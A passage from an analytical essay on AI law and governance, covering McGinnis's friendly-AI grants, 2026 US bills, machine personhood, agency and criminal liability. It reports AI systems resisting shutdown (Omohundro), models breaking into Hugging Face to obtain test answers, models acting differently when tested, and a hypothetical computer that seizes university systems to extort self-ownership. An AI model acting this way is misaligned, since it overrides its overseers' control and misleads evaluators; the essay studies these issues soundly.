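Much would also have depended on who sat on the panels. In *Technologies of Future Governments and Electorates* (2013), a blog review of McGinnis's later book, an algorithmic trader complained that McGinnis took his view of AI from a small circle around the Singularity Institute. Research on friendly AI there was mostly mathematical logic. The reviewer wanted far more of the money to go to machine learning, in which programs learn from data, because it already produced useful tools and seemed much less likely to wipe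 out humanity.

Today's most capable AI systems came from machine learning. A panel that shared the reviewer's views would have backed that technology but might have seen little need for safeguards, while one drawn from the institute's circle would have taken the danger seriously but funded work far removed from machine learning.

If the panels of scientists that award grants can judge safeguards, they could also review a company's project before its release. LessWrong's *Regulation and AI Risk* describes a 2012 proposal by Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox for AGI research to be evaluated by boards like those that oversee medical research at universities. McGinnis's objection that the government lacks knowledge therefore applies to a fixed list of requirements but not to case-by-case review by experts.

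McGinnis could have given a better reason to prefer grants, which is that mistakes do less harm. A researcher can look for money elsewhere if a grant panel wrongly rejects them, but has to stop if a regulator does.

### Funding capability and safety together

McGinnis wanted each project to advance AI as well as make it safe. Whether this reduces the danger depends on which of the two the grants speed up more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous AI would arrive in 20 years and the knowledge of how to control it in 25. If grants bring both forward by five years, the five-year gap remains, but it closes if they bring forward only the safety knowledge by that amount.

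McGinnis combined safety research with capability research because an AI can protect people from other AIs only if it is capable enough. But his plan then requires the friendly AI project to get ahead of companies and armies and stay ahead, which is unlikely for a programme that starts out "quite modest and inexpensive". Any results it published about building capable AI would also help developers who skipped the safeguards.

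Governments have since funded similar work. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million grant programme run with private donors. The programme excluded proposals that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better performance at ordinary tasks, which ruled out the combination McGinnis wanted. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, with about £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under control.

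These programmes suggest that experts can choose among safety projects without first agreeing on what a safe AGI would be. But the programmes are far too small to put a friendly AI in the lead. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that training GPT-4 alone cost more than $100 million.

### Does indifference cure easily?

McGinnis was right that a machine need not want power in the way people do. Evolution favoured animals that put themselves and their relatives first, but developers don't have to build AI that way. He acknowledged that an AI might still come to want power, either because developers created it through a tournament in which each version had to defeat the others or because the desire emerged unplanned.

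Two years before the essay, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had explained how a machine could behave as if it wanted power without any evolved drive. Most goals are easier to reach with more money and computers, and hard to reach once the machine is off. A system built only to prove theorems would therefore have a reason to acquire more computers and resist being shut down. McGinnis did not address this argument. If it is correct, an indifferent AI is dangerous because it will compete with people for resources unless its goals prevent this.

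McGinnis thought programmers could make an AI weigh human values, and added that "the key will be to assure such programming". Assuring it is most of the problem, because engineers do not write a modern AI's goals one at a time, as they wrote the rules of an expert system. McGinnis described this change himself in a 2017 Law & Liberty essay, *Accelerate Rather than Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, noting that Google's AlphaGo had learned Go from 30 million games without anyone programming its strategy. Developers who cannot write down how a machine should play cannot easily write down what it should value either, so they have to train it and then find out whether the training worked.

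Recent events also suggest that the problem has no easy cure. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 apparently did so without malice, to find the answers to a test. LawAI, a research group on AI law, reports that within a few weeks OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all announced serious failures to contain AI agents. None of these failures was an existential catastrophe, but some of the best-funded developers in the world could not reliably keep their systems within the limits they had set.

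### The forecasts and the garage

McGinnis took most of his forecasts from technologists, and his hardware forecast has held up fairly well. In 2022 the US supercomputer Frontier passed the estimate of the human brain's computing speed that Scherer used, about a billion billion calculations a second, though such estimates vary enormously. McGinnis also reported that computers were expected to generate testable hypotheses by 2020. Adam, a laboratory robot in Wales, had already done this for yeast genes by 2009.

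Another forecast was that computers would be a million times more powerful in 30 years. McGinnis based his case on Moore's law, which he described as the number of transistors on a chip doubling every 18 months to two years. The forecast holds only at the faster rate, which gives 20 doublings in 30 years, or an increase of about a million times. Doubling every two years gives 15 doublings, or an increase of about 33,000 times.

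Of McGinnis's arguments, the one about researchers working in garages has aged worst. In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the cost of the models then in training at about $1 billion each, and spending has risen since. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) mentions a proposal for the US government to invest trillions of dollars in its own AGI project. Frontier models also need advanced chips, which come from very few factories, and data centres that use enormous amounts of electricity. Inspectors could find these facilities much more easily than a researcher in a garage.

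The verification argument is weaker as a result, but it still has some force. An international agreement could limit large data centres, and some researchers want governments to start building the technical and legal means for a coordinated halt. But small groups can still have important ideas, and people can copy or steal a finished model's files and run them on far fewer chips than it took to train the model. McGinnis also hedged, writing that prohibitions would fail "at least under current technology and current geopolitics".

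A more basic problem is that most of McGinnis's evidence is about bans, but he draws a conclusion about heavy regulation of any kind. The United States can require a company to test a chatbot before selling it to the public without North Korea's cooperation, and it can exempt the military from the rule. The rule might slow the company down, which McGinnis would consider a serious drawback. But his strongest argument, that nobody can verify a worldwide ban, does not apply to a domestic testing rule.

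### From rogue states to China

In 2013 McGinnis published *Accelerating Democracy*, a book about using technology to improve government. In a short article on its themes, he wrote that AI would find patterns that people miss in events, and would help predict dangers and identify policies to prevent them. The blog reviewer quotes the book's policy for AI as "substantial government support for Friendly AI" and objects that McGinnis barely explained it. The reviewer thought the research McGinnis wanted to fund would produce no tools for analysing data for decades, if ever.

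The reviewer also cited the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who worried more that "nasty people" would misuse early AGI than that it would escape control. Misuse is a serious gap in McGinnis's plan, because safeguards that keep an AI from deciding on its own to harm people may not stop it from harming them on its owner's orders.

McGinnis returned to the subject in 2017, after the entrepreneur Elon Musk asked US state governors to support bodies that would direct the development of AI. In an essay for Law & Liberty, McGinnis replied that governments should accelerate AI instead. In 2010 he had mostly worried about rogue states, but now he worried about China. He feared that the United States might fall behind even without regulation, because China's larger population generates more data for training AI. He recommended green cards, after security vetting, for foreigners with doctorates and for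 students accepted by US doctoral programmes in computer science. He also repeated his call for friendly AI grants.

McGinnis added that less free societies were more likely to produce malevolent AI, because researchers there would face less criticism for developing it. This is a reason to want AI developed in open societies, but it does not support developing it faster. Critics can restrain a developer only if they know what it is doing and it has time to respond, and a race makes both less likely.

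### Would winning the race make anyone safer?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) attacks the idea that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race, and calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice". A footnote describes McGinnis as a supporter of light-touch governance, in contrast to Scherer. That description only partly fits McGinnis, since he wanted the government to fund safety, but he did believe that restraint at home would give foreign rivals an advantage.

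Abiri argues that the Regulation Sacrifice makes sense only if a lead in AI lasts, regulation slows innovation substantially, and moving faster improves national security overall, and that all three assumptions are false. On the first, the performance gap between US and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. A supporter of the race could answer that a narrow lead is a reason to hurry. The figure is a stronger objection to McGinnis's own plan, because a friendly AI that needs a head start to protect people would not keep it for long.

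Abiri's evidence that regulation does not hold back innovation is less convincing. Abiri acknowledges in another footnote that much of the research concerns environmental rules. With a limit on car exhaust, engineers know what to improve and can find a cheaper way to do it. There might be no cheap way to comply with a rule that delays an AI model until someone can show it is safe, because nobody knows how to show this for a very capable system.

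The most important disagreement is about whether countries can control the AI they build. A nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage because it does what the owner wants. Abiri warns that racing countries will deploy AGI they cannot control, in which case the country that finishes first gains nothing. McGinnis assumed that the United States would have "powerful incentives" to restrain its military AI. It would, but it might still not know how. His argument for building advanced AI before a hostile state does is strong if control proves easy. If control proves hard, each country has a selfish reason to slow down, though it still has to persuade the others that the danger is real.

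### What Congress is considering in 2026

Winter and Bullock take a position between McGinnis and the supporters of strict rules. They want governments to avoid overregulating AI now but spend heavily to prepare for regulating it later. Like McGinnis, they doubt that restricting research in democracies would make the world safer, because authoritarian states would almost certainly continue theirs. They also share his low opinion of officials' foresight, citing a 1992 US law on home audio taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete.

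But McGinnis treated the government's ignorance as a reason not to regulate, whereas Winter and Bullock want to reduce that ignorance by hiring experts and giving regulators better information. This takes years, so a government that waits for clear proof of danger will probably start too late. Winter and Bullock point out that nobody would leave the sale of nuclear weapons to the market. If AI becomes comparably powerful, some regulation will be unavoidable, and a government without expertise will regulate it badly.

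Many campaigners now want binding rules. In a September 2026 letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition asked the Senate to let the government set mandatory safety standards and to require independent audits. Calls for relinquishment have also returned. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, but that senators did not expect his proposal or two rival ones to move forward.

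By early December Congress had three more detailed proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in who does the testing and what a developer has to satisfy:

| | Who tests | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
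| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, before internal use as well as release |

The FRONTIER Act is the most consistent with McGinnis's doubts about detailed requirements. The SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three with a Republican backer, departs furthest from his views. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It would also let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require meaningful human oversight and limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Hashim and colleagues say these powers would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research.

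All three bills rely on evaluators to recognise a dangerous model, and McGinnis's panels would have faced a similar problem. The evaluators can test a finished system, whereas his panels would have had only a proposal. But a test can miss dangerous behaviour, particularly if the model behaves differently when nobody is testing it. The SAFE AI Act would allow emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

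None of the three is law. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) notes that any bill would have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light-touch regulation. A successful veto would preserve much of the federal restraint that McGinnis wanted, but not provide the grants that were supposed to make restraint safe.

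## Personhood, agency and criminal guilt: Hubbard, Chopra and White, and Hallevy

Four writers returned to the older question of whether, when a machine acts, the law should apply to the machine or to the people behind it. F. Patrick Hubbard, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, would apply it to the machine once the machine had passed a test of its capacities. Samir Chopra, a philosopher, and Laurence White, a lawyer, would usually apply it to whoever was using the machine, under the rules that govern human agents. Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli professor of criminal law, thought a court could convict both the machine and the people behind it.

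### A computer that refuses to be property

*Do Androids Dream?* (Hubbard, 2011) begins with a message on every screen at a university, in which the university's computer system announces that it is a person and refuses to be a slave. It offers 70% of its computing capacity in return for power and upkeep, and until the university agrees, no desktop computer will work while connected to the internet. The system has already merged with others at different campuses, government offices and large businesses, so trying to shut it down looks useless.

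The machine is making two claims: that it has the capacities of a person, and that it therefore has a right to own itself. To prove the first claim under Hubbard's test, it has to show three things by its behaviour:

1. It can interact with its environment and engage in complex thought and communication.
2. It has a sense of being a self, with a concern for achieving its plan or purpose in life.
3. It can live in a community with other persons based on, at least, mutual self-interest.

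The first requirement includes learning from experience, but the machine need not be a genius. To meet the second, it must have a life plan and care about both its own survival and some purpose beyond it, though the purpose can be trivial. A thermostat fails because it has a goal but doesn't care whether the room gets warm, and Hubbard thought the robots of his day were complicated thermostats. He borrowed the political philosopher John Rawls's example of a man who earns his living by solving mathematical problems and whose great pleasure is counting blades of grass. A machine with the same ambition would meet the second requirement. It would not need to feel rage or deep sorrow, since people who seem to lack some emotions are still persons.

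Hubbard deliberately set the third requirement low, asking only for a *modus vivendi*, an arrangement that each side keeps only because breaking it would not benefit that side. Rawls distinguished this from a community whose members share a sense of fairness. Hubbard expected people to deny that a machine could have a sense of justice, whatever the evidence, and he noted that countries often deal with one another through a *modus vivendi*. He also suspected that a machine, like a child, might learn to be fair only after others had treated it as a person.

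A *modus vivendi* lasts only while the two sides' interests happen to coincide, as Rawls pointed out. The computer in Hubbard's story bargains because it needs electricity and maintenance. If it could provide both for itself, it could still pass Hubbard's test but would have much less reason to keep its side of the deal.

The second requirement has a related drawback. Omohundro warned in 2008 that a machine with almost any goal might resist being switched off. If a developer managed to remove all concern for survival to make the machine safer, the machine would also lose its claim to freedom under Hubbard's test.

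Hubbard's test requires a machine to have a life plan that covers a substantial period and to understand how to carry it out. A language model can now describe a life plan on request because it has learned from a vast amount of human writing, but a description is not enough to meet the test. A court would need to watch what the machine did over months or years.

### Reasons to free it, and whether it could vote

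Hubbard argued that a machine that passes the test has a prima facie right to own itself, which holds unless somebody gives a very good reason against it. He considered three possible reasons, including that slaves are useful to their owners, but he said this no more justifies enslaving machines than it justifies enslaving people.

Another was that the machine's makers had paid for it. Solum had answered a similar argument by pointing out that parents do not own their children. Hubbard saw a difference, because parents know they are raising a person, while a company that spends millions on a computer expects a return. He suggested that the machine could repay what it cost to make, and the company would absorb whatever the machine could not afford.

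Hubbard took the third reason, that machines might replace human beings as the dominant species, more seriously. He accepted that it could be prudent to deny or limit personhood for a machine able to do this, but its owners would have to keep it under control, which might be very difficult. Restrictions on research would also be hard to enforce. He thought it would be a form of genocide to destroy or "lobotomize" machines that had already become persons.

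On the other side, Hubbard argued mainly from consistency. Locke had argued that people should be equal because they have the same faculties. If a machine has equivalent faculties, it is hard to see why it should matter that somebody built it. Hubbard also gave practical reasons for granting machines rights. A country with free, self-conscious computers might do better economically than one without them. A machine with rights has something to lose by breaking the rules, while one without rights might start wanting to dominate people in order to escape their control, even if it never wanted to before.

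Hubbard's practical reasons are strongest when people and machines have roughly equal power. A much stronger machine would not need legal rights to get what it wanted, so offering it rights would give it little reason to cooperate.

Even if a machine owned itself, the law would still have to decide whether it could vote. Hubbard asked whether each machine should have one vote even if a factory could mass-produce such machines. He also asked whether machines could hold office, give money to candidates or marry humans, whether humans should get preference for jobs, and whether the law should stop a very long-lived machine from accumulating enormous wealth. If a machine committed a crime and then copied itself, the law would have to decide which copy was guilty. Hubbard thought limits on copying might be necessary but expected them to be extremely hard to write and enforce.

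He left these questions for later, reasoning that other rights mean little to a being whose owner can take them away. But the question about copies can't be postponed, because if the university's computer won its freedom and made a million copies of itself the same day, every copy would pass the test.

### A camera at the wrong price

Chopra and White's *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) started with the automated systems that companies were already using to deal with customers. Their earlier paper, *Artificial Agents*, sets out the problem these systems create for contract law. A contract needs two parties who agree to its terms, and a program is not a legal person, so the parties to an online sale must be the shop and the customer. But the people at the shop may not know that the sale has happened.

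The result depends heavily on which solution is used, as an invented example shows. A shop normally sells a camera for $900 and sets its pricing program never to discount it by more than 20%. Customers cannot see this instruction. The program malfunctions and sells three cameras, for $810, $600 and $90.

If the program is a tool, whatever it does, including its mistakes, counts as the shop's own act, so the shop has to deliver all three cameras. It may be able to recover its losses from the program's designer.

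If the program is an agent, the result depends on its authority. The $810 sale is within the shop's instructions. The shop must also honor the $600 sale, which is outside them, because it has let customers believe that the program can set prices, and a one-third discount is believable. Lawyers call this apparent authority. No reasonable customer would think the shop had agreed to sell a $900 camera for $90, so the shop can refuse that sale. The customer cannot sue the program, because it is not a person.

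If the program is a person, the shop can still refuse the $90 sale, but the customer can sue the program for claiming an authority it did not have. The program would then need its own money to pay the damages.

| Program treated as | $810 sale | $600 sale | $90 sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Shop must deliver | Shop must deliver | Shop must deliver |
| Agent | Shop must deliver | Shop must deliver | Shop can refuse |
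| Person | Shop must deliver | Shop must deliver | Shop can refuse, and the customer can sue the program |

The three approaches differ only over the $90 camera. Chopra and White noted that a court could treat the program as a tool and still hold that customers may rely only on reasonable prices. Each of these sales would then have the same outcome whether the court treated the program as a tool or as an agent.

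They also distinguished autonomy from unpredictability. A good employee makes decisions without asking the boss and still stays within known limits, and a program can do the same. In their view, a shop should not escape a contract merely because the program chose the terms itself. The hard cases arise when the program behaves erratically, and the choice of rule then determines whether the shop or the customer bears the loss.

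Critics had objected that a program cannot be an agent because it is not a person and cannot really make promises. Chopra and White replied that Roman slaves were not legal persons either, yet could make contracts for their masters. They also argued that a program that emails the right details to the customer and updates the shop's records does all that a telephone clerk would do. They thought courts should take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, explaining a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs and aims to it. They conceded that the rule requiring an agent to be of sound mind would have to be adapted for programs.

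In their paper, Chopra and White rejected personhood as a solution for contracts. Customers rarely need to sue an agent for exceeding its authority, so they would lose little if they could not. It is also unclear what would count as one program, since many copies working together could be one person or many. Chopra and White expected courts to keep treating programs as tools for some time, and perhaps later to treat them like slaves under Roman law and then as persons.

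Singapore's courts have since decided a real mispricing case. In 2017 a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine let a customer's trading program sell one currency for another at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and the customer sued. A court can sometimes cancel a sale if one side knew that the other had made a mistake. According to *Agentic commerce*, an article by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, Quoine therefore argued that the program was more than a tool, so that its knowledge would count as the customer's. The courts looked instead at what the programmer had known when writing the program, and Quoine lost. The outcome resembles the top row of the table, in which even an absurd price stands.

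### Objections to the theory

In February 2012 the law blog Concurring Opinions held an online symposium on Chopra and White's book. Chopra observed in *Artificial Agents and the Law* that most of the early contributors discussed the book's most speculative claim, that legal personhood for programs is coherent and might come in the future. The book's incremental arguments about agency were meant for the present.

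Ryan Calo, a law professor, wrote that he did not know whether an autonomous robot was like a hammer. Chopra (2012), in *Report on Concurring Opinions Symposium on Artificial Agents*, called this a "bizarre admission" and asked whether NASA would send a hammer to explore Mars. His reply shows that a robot is unlike a hammer, but not that it is much like an employee. Deborah DeMott, an authority on agency law, doubted that the doctrine fitted programs exactly, although she found the attempt to apply it "lively and ingenious".

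Ian Kerr, a Canadian law professor, thought the book relied too much on old categories and that programs might need new ones. But he also thought the gradual development of the common law was the best way to deal with them. Chopra agreed, and said the book was only a first attempt to adapt existing rules. This is a reasonable defence for online shops, where mistakes are usually small and judges can correct a bad rule in the next case, but it would not be enough for a machine whose first serious mistake was a catastrophe.

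In *How Law Responds to Complex Systems* (2012), the law professor James Grimmelmann argued that personhood works only for something that acts as a single entity and responds to reasons, rewards and punishments. Companies qualify because their officers keep them acting as one, but a market does not act as one and nobody can punish it. By this standard, a program that runs as thousands of changing copies would be a poor candidate for personhood, however intelligent it was.

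Agency law is also limited because an agent acts for somebody. In *Machines Without Principals*, the law professor David Vladeck observes that HAL, the computer that turns on its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, at some point became the agent of no one. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt reports an apparent consensus that programs cannot be agents at common law, though Chopra and White are among those who disagree. One way to reconcile the two sides is to apply agency law more readily to more autonomous programs. Chesterman thinks almost the opposite, that agency stops being useful when a machine's speed and autonomy become most troublesome. HAL's example supports Chesterman, because a machine that has stopped serving anyone is as autonomous as a machine can be, yet it is nobody's agent.

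### Can a robot be guilty of a crime?

Hallevy's *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010) proposed three models of criminal liability. The models can apply together, so convicting a machine would not excuse the people behind it.

Hallevy called the first model perpetration via another. A man who persuades a small child to steal a wallet is the thief, and the child is his innocent instrument. Likewise, a programmer who writes software that makes a factory robot burn the factory down at night is guilty of arson. A user can be guilty too, for example by ordering a household robot to attack a visitor. This model is the least controversial, because the machine has the same role as a weapon or a trained dog.

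The second model, natural and probable consequence, covers crimes that nobody ordered. Hallevy imagined an automatic pilot programmed to protect its mission. When the human pilot tries to turn back because of a storm, the program treats him as a threat to the mission and kills him. The programmer did not intend this, but may be guilty of a crime of negligence if a reasonable programmer would have foreseen it. The programmer faces more serious liability if the original plan was criminal. Someone who builds a robot to rob a bank can be responsible for a killing during the robbery, as a human accomplice can.

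Under the third model, direct liability, a court could convict the machine itself. Most crimes require an act and a mental state. A robot that swings its arm has performed an act. Hallevy thought it could also have the mental state, because criminal law usually requires only knowledge or intention, and few crimes require hatred or any other feeling. In his view, a machine that takes in facts through its sensors and processes them has knowledge, and one that pursues a goal can have intention. He also suggested defences, comparing a malfunctioning program to an insane defendant and one infected with a virus to an intoxicated person.

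The weak point in Hallevy's argument is the claim that processing data amounts to knowing something. He opened the article with the death of a worker at a Japanese motorcycle factory in 1981. In his account, the robot identified the man as a threat to its mission and calculated that the most efficient solution was to push him into another machine. Factory robots in 1981 repeated fixed movements and made no such calculations. If that robot can be described as having knowledge and intention, so can almost any machine, and a court would need a stricter test before convicting one.

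Hallevy then adapted human punishments to machines. For each one, he asked what it takes from the offender and what would take the same thing from a machine. Deletion would replace execution, and a period out of use would replace prison. A machine could do community service as a person does, and if it had no money for a fine, it could pay in labour.

The obvious objection to punishing machines is that a threat deters only those who care about the outcome, and a machine like a thermostat does not care whether it is running. A machine that passed Hubbard's test would care about its survival and its plans, so it might be deterred. Even then, deleting one copy might matter little to a machine that had others.

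Punishment can also protect people or reform the offender, but the supervisors in Moussa and Windle's plan could delete or modify a dangerous AI without convicting it, just as a regulator can recall cars with faulty brakes. Convicting an AI might deter companies from releasing dangerous machines, because they would lose valuable property, but fining the company would do this more directly. The remaining purpose is public condemnation, which might comfort some victims, though others would probably feel that the court had tried the wrong defendant.

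Hallevy's companion article, *I, Robot- I, Criminal*, suggested that people fear AI robots mostly because the robots are not subject to the law. That is doubtful, since a criminal code reassures people only if it affects what potential offenders do. Giannini's thesis, *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, places Hallevy among the "expansionists" and labels him a "believer" in AI.

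### Electronic persons and empty accounts

The debate reached legislators in February 2017, when the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots a special status as "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they caused.

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, and two co-authors published an argument against the idea the same year. They accepted that a legislature could make a robot a legal person and give it some rights and duties without others. They objected that the duties would be hard to enforce. They compared the robot to the International Tin Council, an organisation that a group of governments used to try to control the price of tin. When the price collapsed, the council could not pay its debts. English courts held that the creditors had dealt with the council and not with its member states, so they could not collect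 from the governments either. A company could use a robot the same way, giving it the risky work and little money.

The law sometimes lets creditors reach the people behind a company, but Bryson and her co-authors pointed out that courts do this rarely and unpredictably. A robot might also have nobody behind it. The law could require its makers to fund an account for victims, but the account might be empty when a victim needed it. Compulsory insurance would largely solve this problem, but, as with the florist's delivery robot, it would not require the robot to be a legal person.

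They also denied that anyone had a moral duty to recognise robots as persons, partly because nobody has to build robots that deserve rights. This is a good reason not to build Hubbard's computer, but it is less useful to a judge once someone has built it. For that case, they held that a human's rights should prevail over a robot's equally weighty rights.

### Laws against personhood for AI

Some US states have barred AI personhood by statute. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026), a Wake Forest Law Review article, examines the laws of Idaho and Utah. Idaho's 2022 statute says that AI, nonhuman animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". Utah's, passed in 2024, forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood for a similar list. In both states, the university's computer would be denied personhood even if it passed every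 part of Hubbard's test.

AI was only one of the sponsors' concerns. Tammy Nichols, who introduced the Idaho bill, warned her colleagues about orangutans with rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Walt Brooks, who sponsored the Utah bill, said it defined personhood as "a human being, and that's it".

Utah's law does not limit personhood to human beings, because companies are still persons there. Liebman argues that the statutes conflict with both the orthodox definition of a legal person and its main rival, which treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties and allows an entity to have only some of them. Neither definition is limited to human beings. A 2023 bill in North Dakota was more consistent, since it would have excluded companies and government bodies too, but legislators removed the prohibition before passing the bill.

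Liebman shows that the statutes are untidy, but they may still be wise, since a legislature can decide that companies are useful persons and that AI systems would not be. A more practical difficulty is that Idaho treats a company as a person even if an AI makes all its decisions. Liebman cites Linda Halsey, who for this reason wants Idaho to repeal its ban on AI personhood.

### Companies run by machines

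In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, Brensing (2026) proposes using company law openly. An AI would run an operating company with a fixed purpose, owned by a holding company under human control. The operating company could hold property, make contracts and appear in court, while the people behind the holding company would remain ultimately liable. Nobody would have to decide whether the AI was conscious. Brensing is developing a pilot with limited companies in the EU.

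The scheme avoids the Tin Council problem if the holding company has enough money. The owners could also end the AI's personhood by closing the operating company, but this would not switch off the AI, and a capable system might carry on without a company. Brensing also describes an objection by the law professor Lynn LoPucki, who warned in 2017 that companies run by algorithms would help people evade responsibility and commit crimes.

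Other recent writers would give machines duties without rights. O'Keefe et al. (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose designing AI agents as legal actors that refuse unlawful instructions. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) explains that this could matter whatever a machine's legal status, because an AI agent that does business unsupervised will either comply with the law or break it, and so becomes a subject of the law in practice. This approach addresses the machine directly, as Hallevy wanted, but it aims to prevent crimes and does not depend on punishment. It works only if developers can make the machine obey the law.

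Alexander and colleagues find that the law still treats AI systems as objects wherever it has addressed the question. They expect this to become awkward if people try to marry companion robots or leave them money. Hubbard raises a similar question about marriage.

On 30 October 2026 Pope Leo XIV warned in an address against giving AI agents legal personhood or rights, saying that this risked obscuring human responsibility. AFPBB News (2026), a Japanese news service, reports that he wanted their developers to bear clear responsibility for what the agents do. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* also covers the address.

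Air Canada had already tried something similar when its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible. Gilbert + Tobin note that the tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. The argument would have been harder to reject if chatbots had been legal persons.

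The pope's position is harder to apply when nobody can find the responsible person, or that person is dead. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that an AI agent should lose its authority to act once it is cut off from the person it works for, and that every system covered by the scheme should then refuse to deal with it. This might prevent further damage, but it would not compensate anyone the agent had already harmed.

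## What counts as a robot, and should some be protected? The We Robot conference of 2012

In April 2012, two months after the online symposium on Chopra and White's book, lawyers and robot builders met in Florida for the first We Robot conference. Chopra commented on Hubbard's new paper about injuries from robots. Ryan Calo, who had said he did not know whether an autonomous robot was like a hammer, moderated a panel. Most speakers were more interested in robots that people already owned or might soon meet at a border crossing than in whether a future machine would deserve its freedom.

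A. Michael Froomkin, a University of Miami law professor who specialised in internet law, organised the conference. He thought that lawyers had started on internet law too late. Miami New Times' *We Robot 2012 Conference at UM Plans for Violent Machine Uprising* (2012) quotes him comparing robotics to the internet of 25 years earlier, except that "robots can hurt people directly." He gave the example of an artificial leg that obeys its wearer's thoughts and kicks an annoying man because the wearer thinks he deserves it. Froomkin said there was no legal framework for deciding who was to blame. That was an exaggeration, since the man could at least sue the leg's maker for negligence, but it is unclear whether a passing thought would count as the wearer's intention to kick. Froomkin did not expect the conference to produce answers.

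### Fifteen presentations

Calo's *We Robot*, a post on a Stanford website, contains the conference's call for papers. The organisers wanted people who build robots to talk to people who make rules for them, and hoped to set a research agenda. They suggested topics such as robots in hospitals and on roads, privacy, inventions made by robots, and software that practises law or medicine without a licence.

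Sessions were meant to open with a discussant rather than a presentation by the author. Everyone was supposed to have read the paper beforehand, and the discussant had up to ten minutes to criticise it. The author then had five minutes to reply, and the rest of the session was open discussion. According to the University of Miami School of Law's *Video Archive of We Robot 2012*, most sessions did start with the discussant. Authors therefore heard objections from people who knew the subject, which they could not count on from law reviews' student editors.

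The programme, in the University of Miami School of Law's *We Robot 2012* (2012), lists 12 papers, two talks by robot makers and one work in progress:

| Subject | Presentations |
|---|---|
| War | 4 |
| Policing and interrogation | 2 |
| Robots as companions or sexual partners | 2 |
| Liability, and leaving decisions to expert robots | 2 |
| Robot makers' own machines | 2 |
| How the law should think about robots | 1 |
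| Machine agency | 1 |
| An online community for robot ethics | 1 |

At least six of the 15 papers, those on policing and companions and those by the robot makers, were about machines in use or close to it. The military papers were about how the laws of war apply to robots, from remote-controlled machines to weapons that operate independently. Josh Storrs Hall probably looked furthest ahead, with his "roadmap" for machine agency. No title on the programme contained the words "artificial intelligence".

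The papers on policing raised practical questions. Lisa Shay and four co-authors discussed machines that enforce the law automatically. The journalist Wendy Grossman, who reported on the conference in *A really fancy hammer with a gun* for the Open Rights Group, explains that enforcement has never been perfect and that a law only has to work well enough to achieve its purpose. A speed limit can slow traffic even if the police miss most speeding drivers. If a machine catches every one of them, the same limit becomes much harsher, although no legislature has changed it. Kristen Thomasen wrote about robot interrogators, such as a proposed immigration kiosk with two screens. An artificial interviewer would ask questions on one screen while the other flashed images and the machine measured the traveller's responses.

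### Robots and metaphors

Neil Richards, a law professor, and William Smart, a roboticist, gave the opening paper, "How Should the Law Think About Robots?" They defined a robot as a "non-biological autonomous agent", meaning something built by people that shows both physical and mental agency but is not alive in the biological sense. A robot vacuum cleaner qualifies because it moves around a room and decides where to go next. A remote-controlled toy car does not, because a person makes its decisions. At the conference, Smart said "My iPad can't stab me in my bed" to explain why a tablet computer does not qualify either.

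They also argued that lawyers understand a new technology by comparing it to something familiar, and that the comparison then shapes the law. Their example was wiretapping. In 1928 the US Supreme Court held that police who tapped a suspect's phone line from outside the house had not carried out a search, partly because it considered telephone wires no more part of a house than the highways they ran along. This poor comparison left phone calls without constitutional protection until 1967, when the court abandoned the approach in a case about a bugged phone booth and held that the Constitution protects people, not places.

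Stanford CIS's *Robot Law, book review* mentions a question about a robot butler that shows how the same thing could happen again. Suppose the police want to know what the butler has seen. If questioning it is like searching a filing cabinet, a warrant will normally be enough. If it is like questioning a spouse, the law may allow a refusal to testify, and someone will have to decide whether the butler or its owner makes that choice. Neither comparison is obviously right, because the butler follows its owner around the house, unlike a filing cabinet, and keeps a perfect recording, unlike a spouse.

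Richards and Smart said very little about specific legal problems. Herbert Burkert, who reviewed the paper for Jotwell in 2014, called it "premature" and meant this as praise, because the authors had examined the metaphors before courts settled on one. But a warning about metaphors does not help a judge much without a way to choose between them. Richards and Smart's one firm rule was never to think of robots as people.

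### The android fallacy

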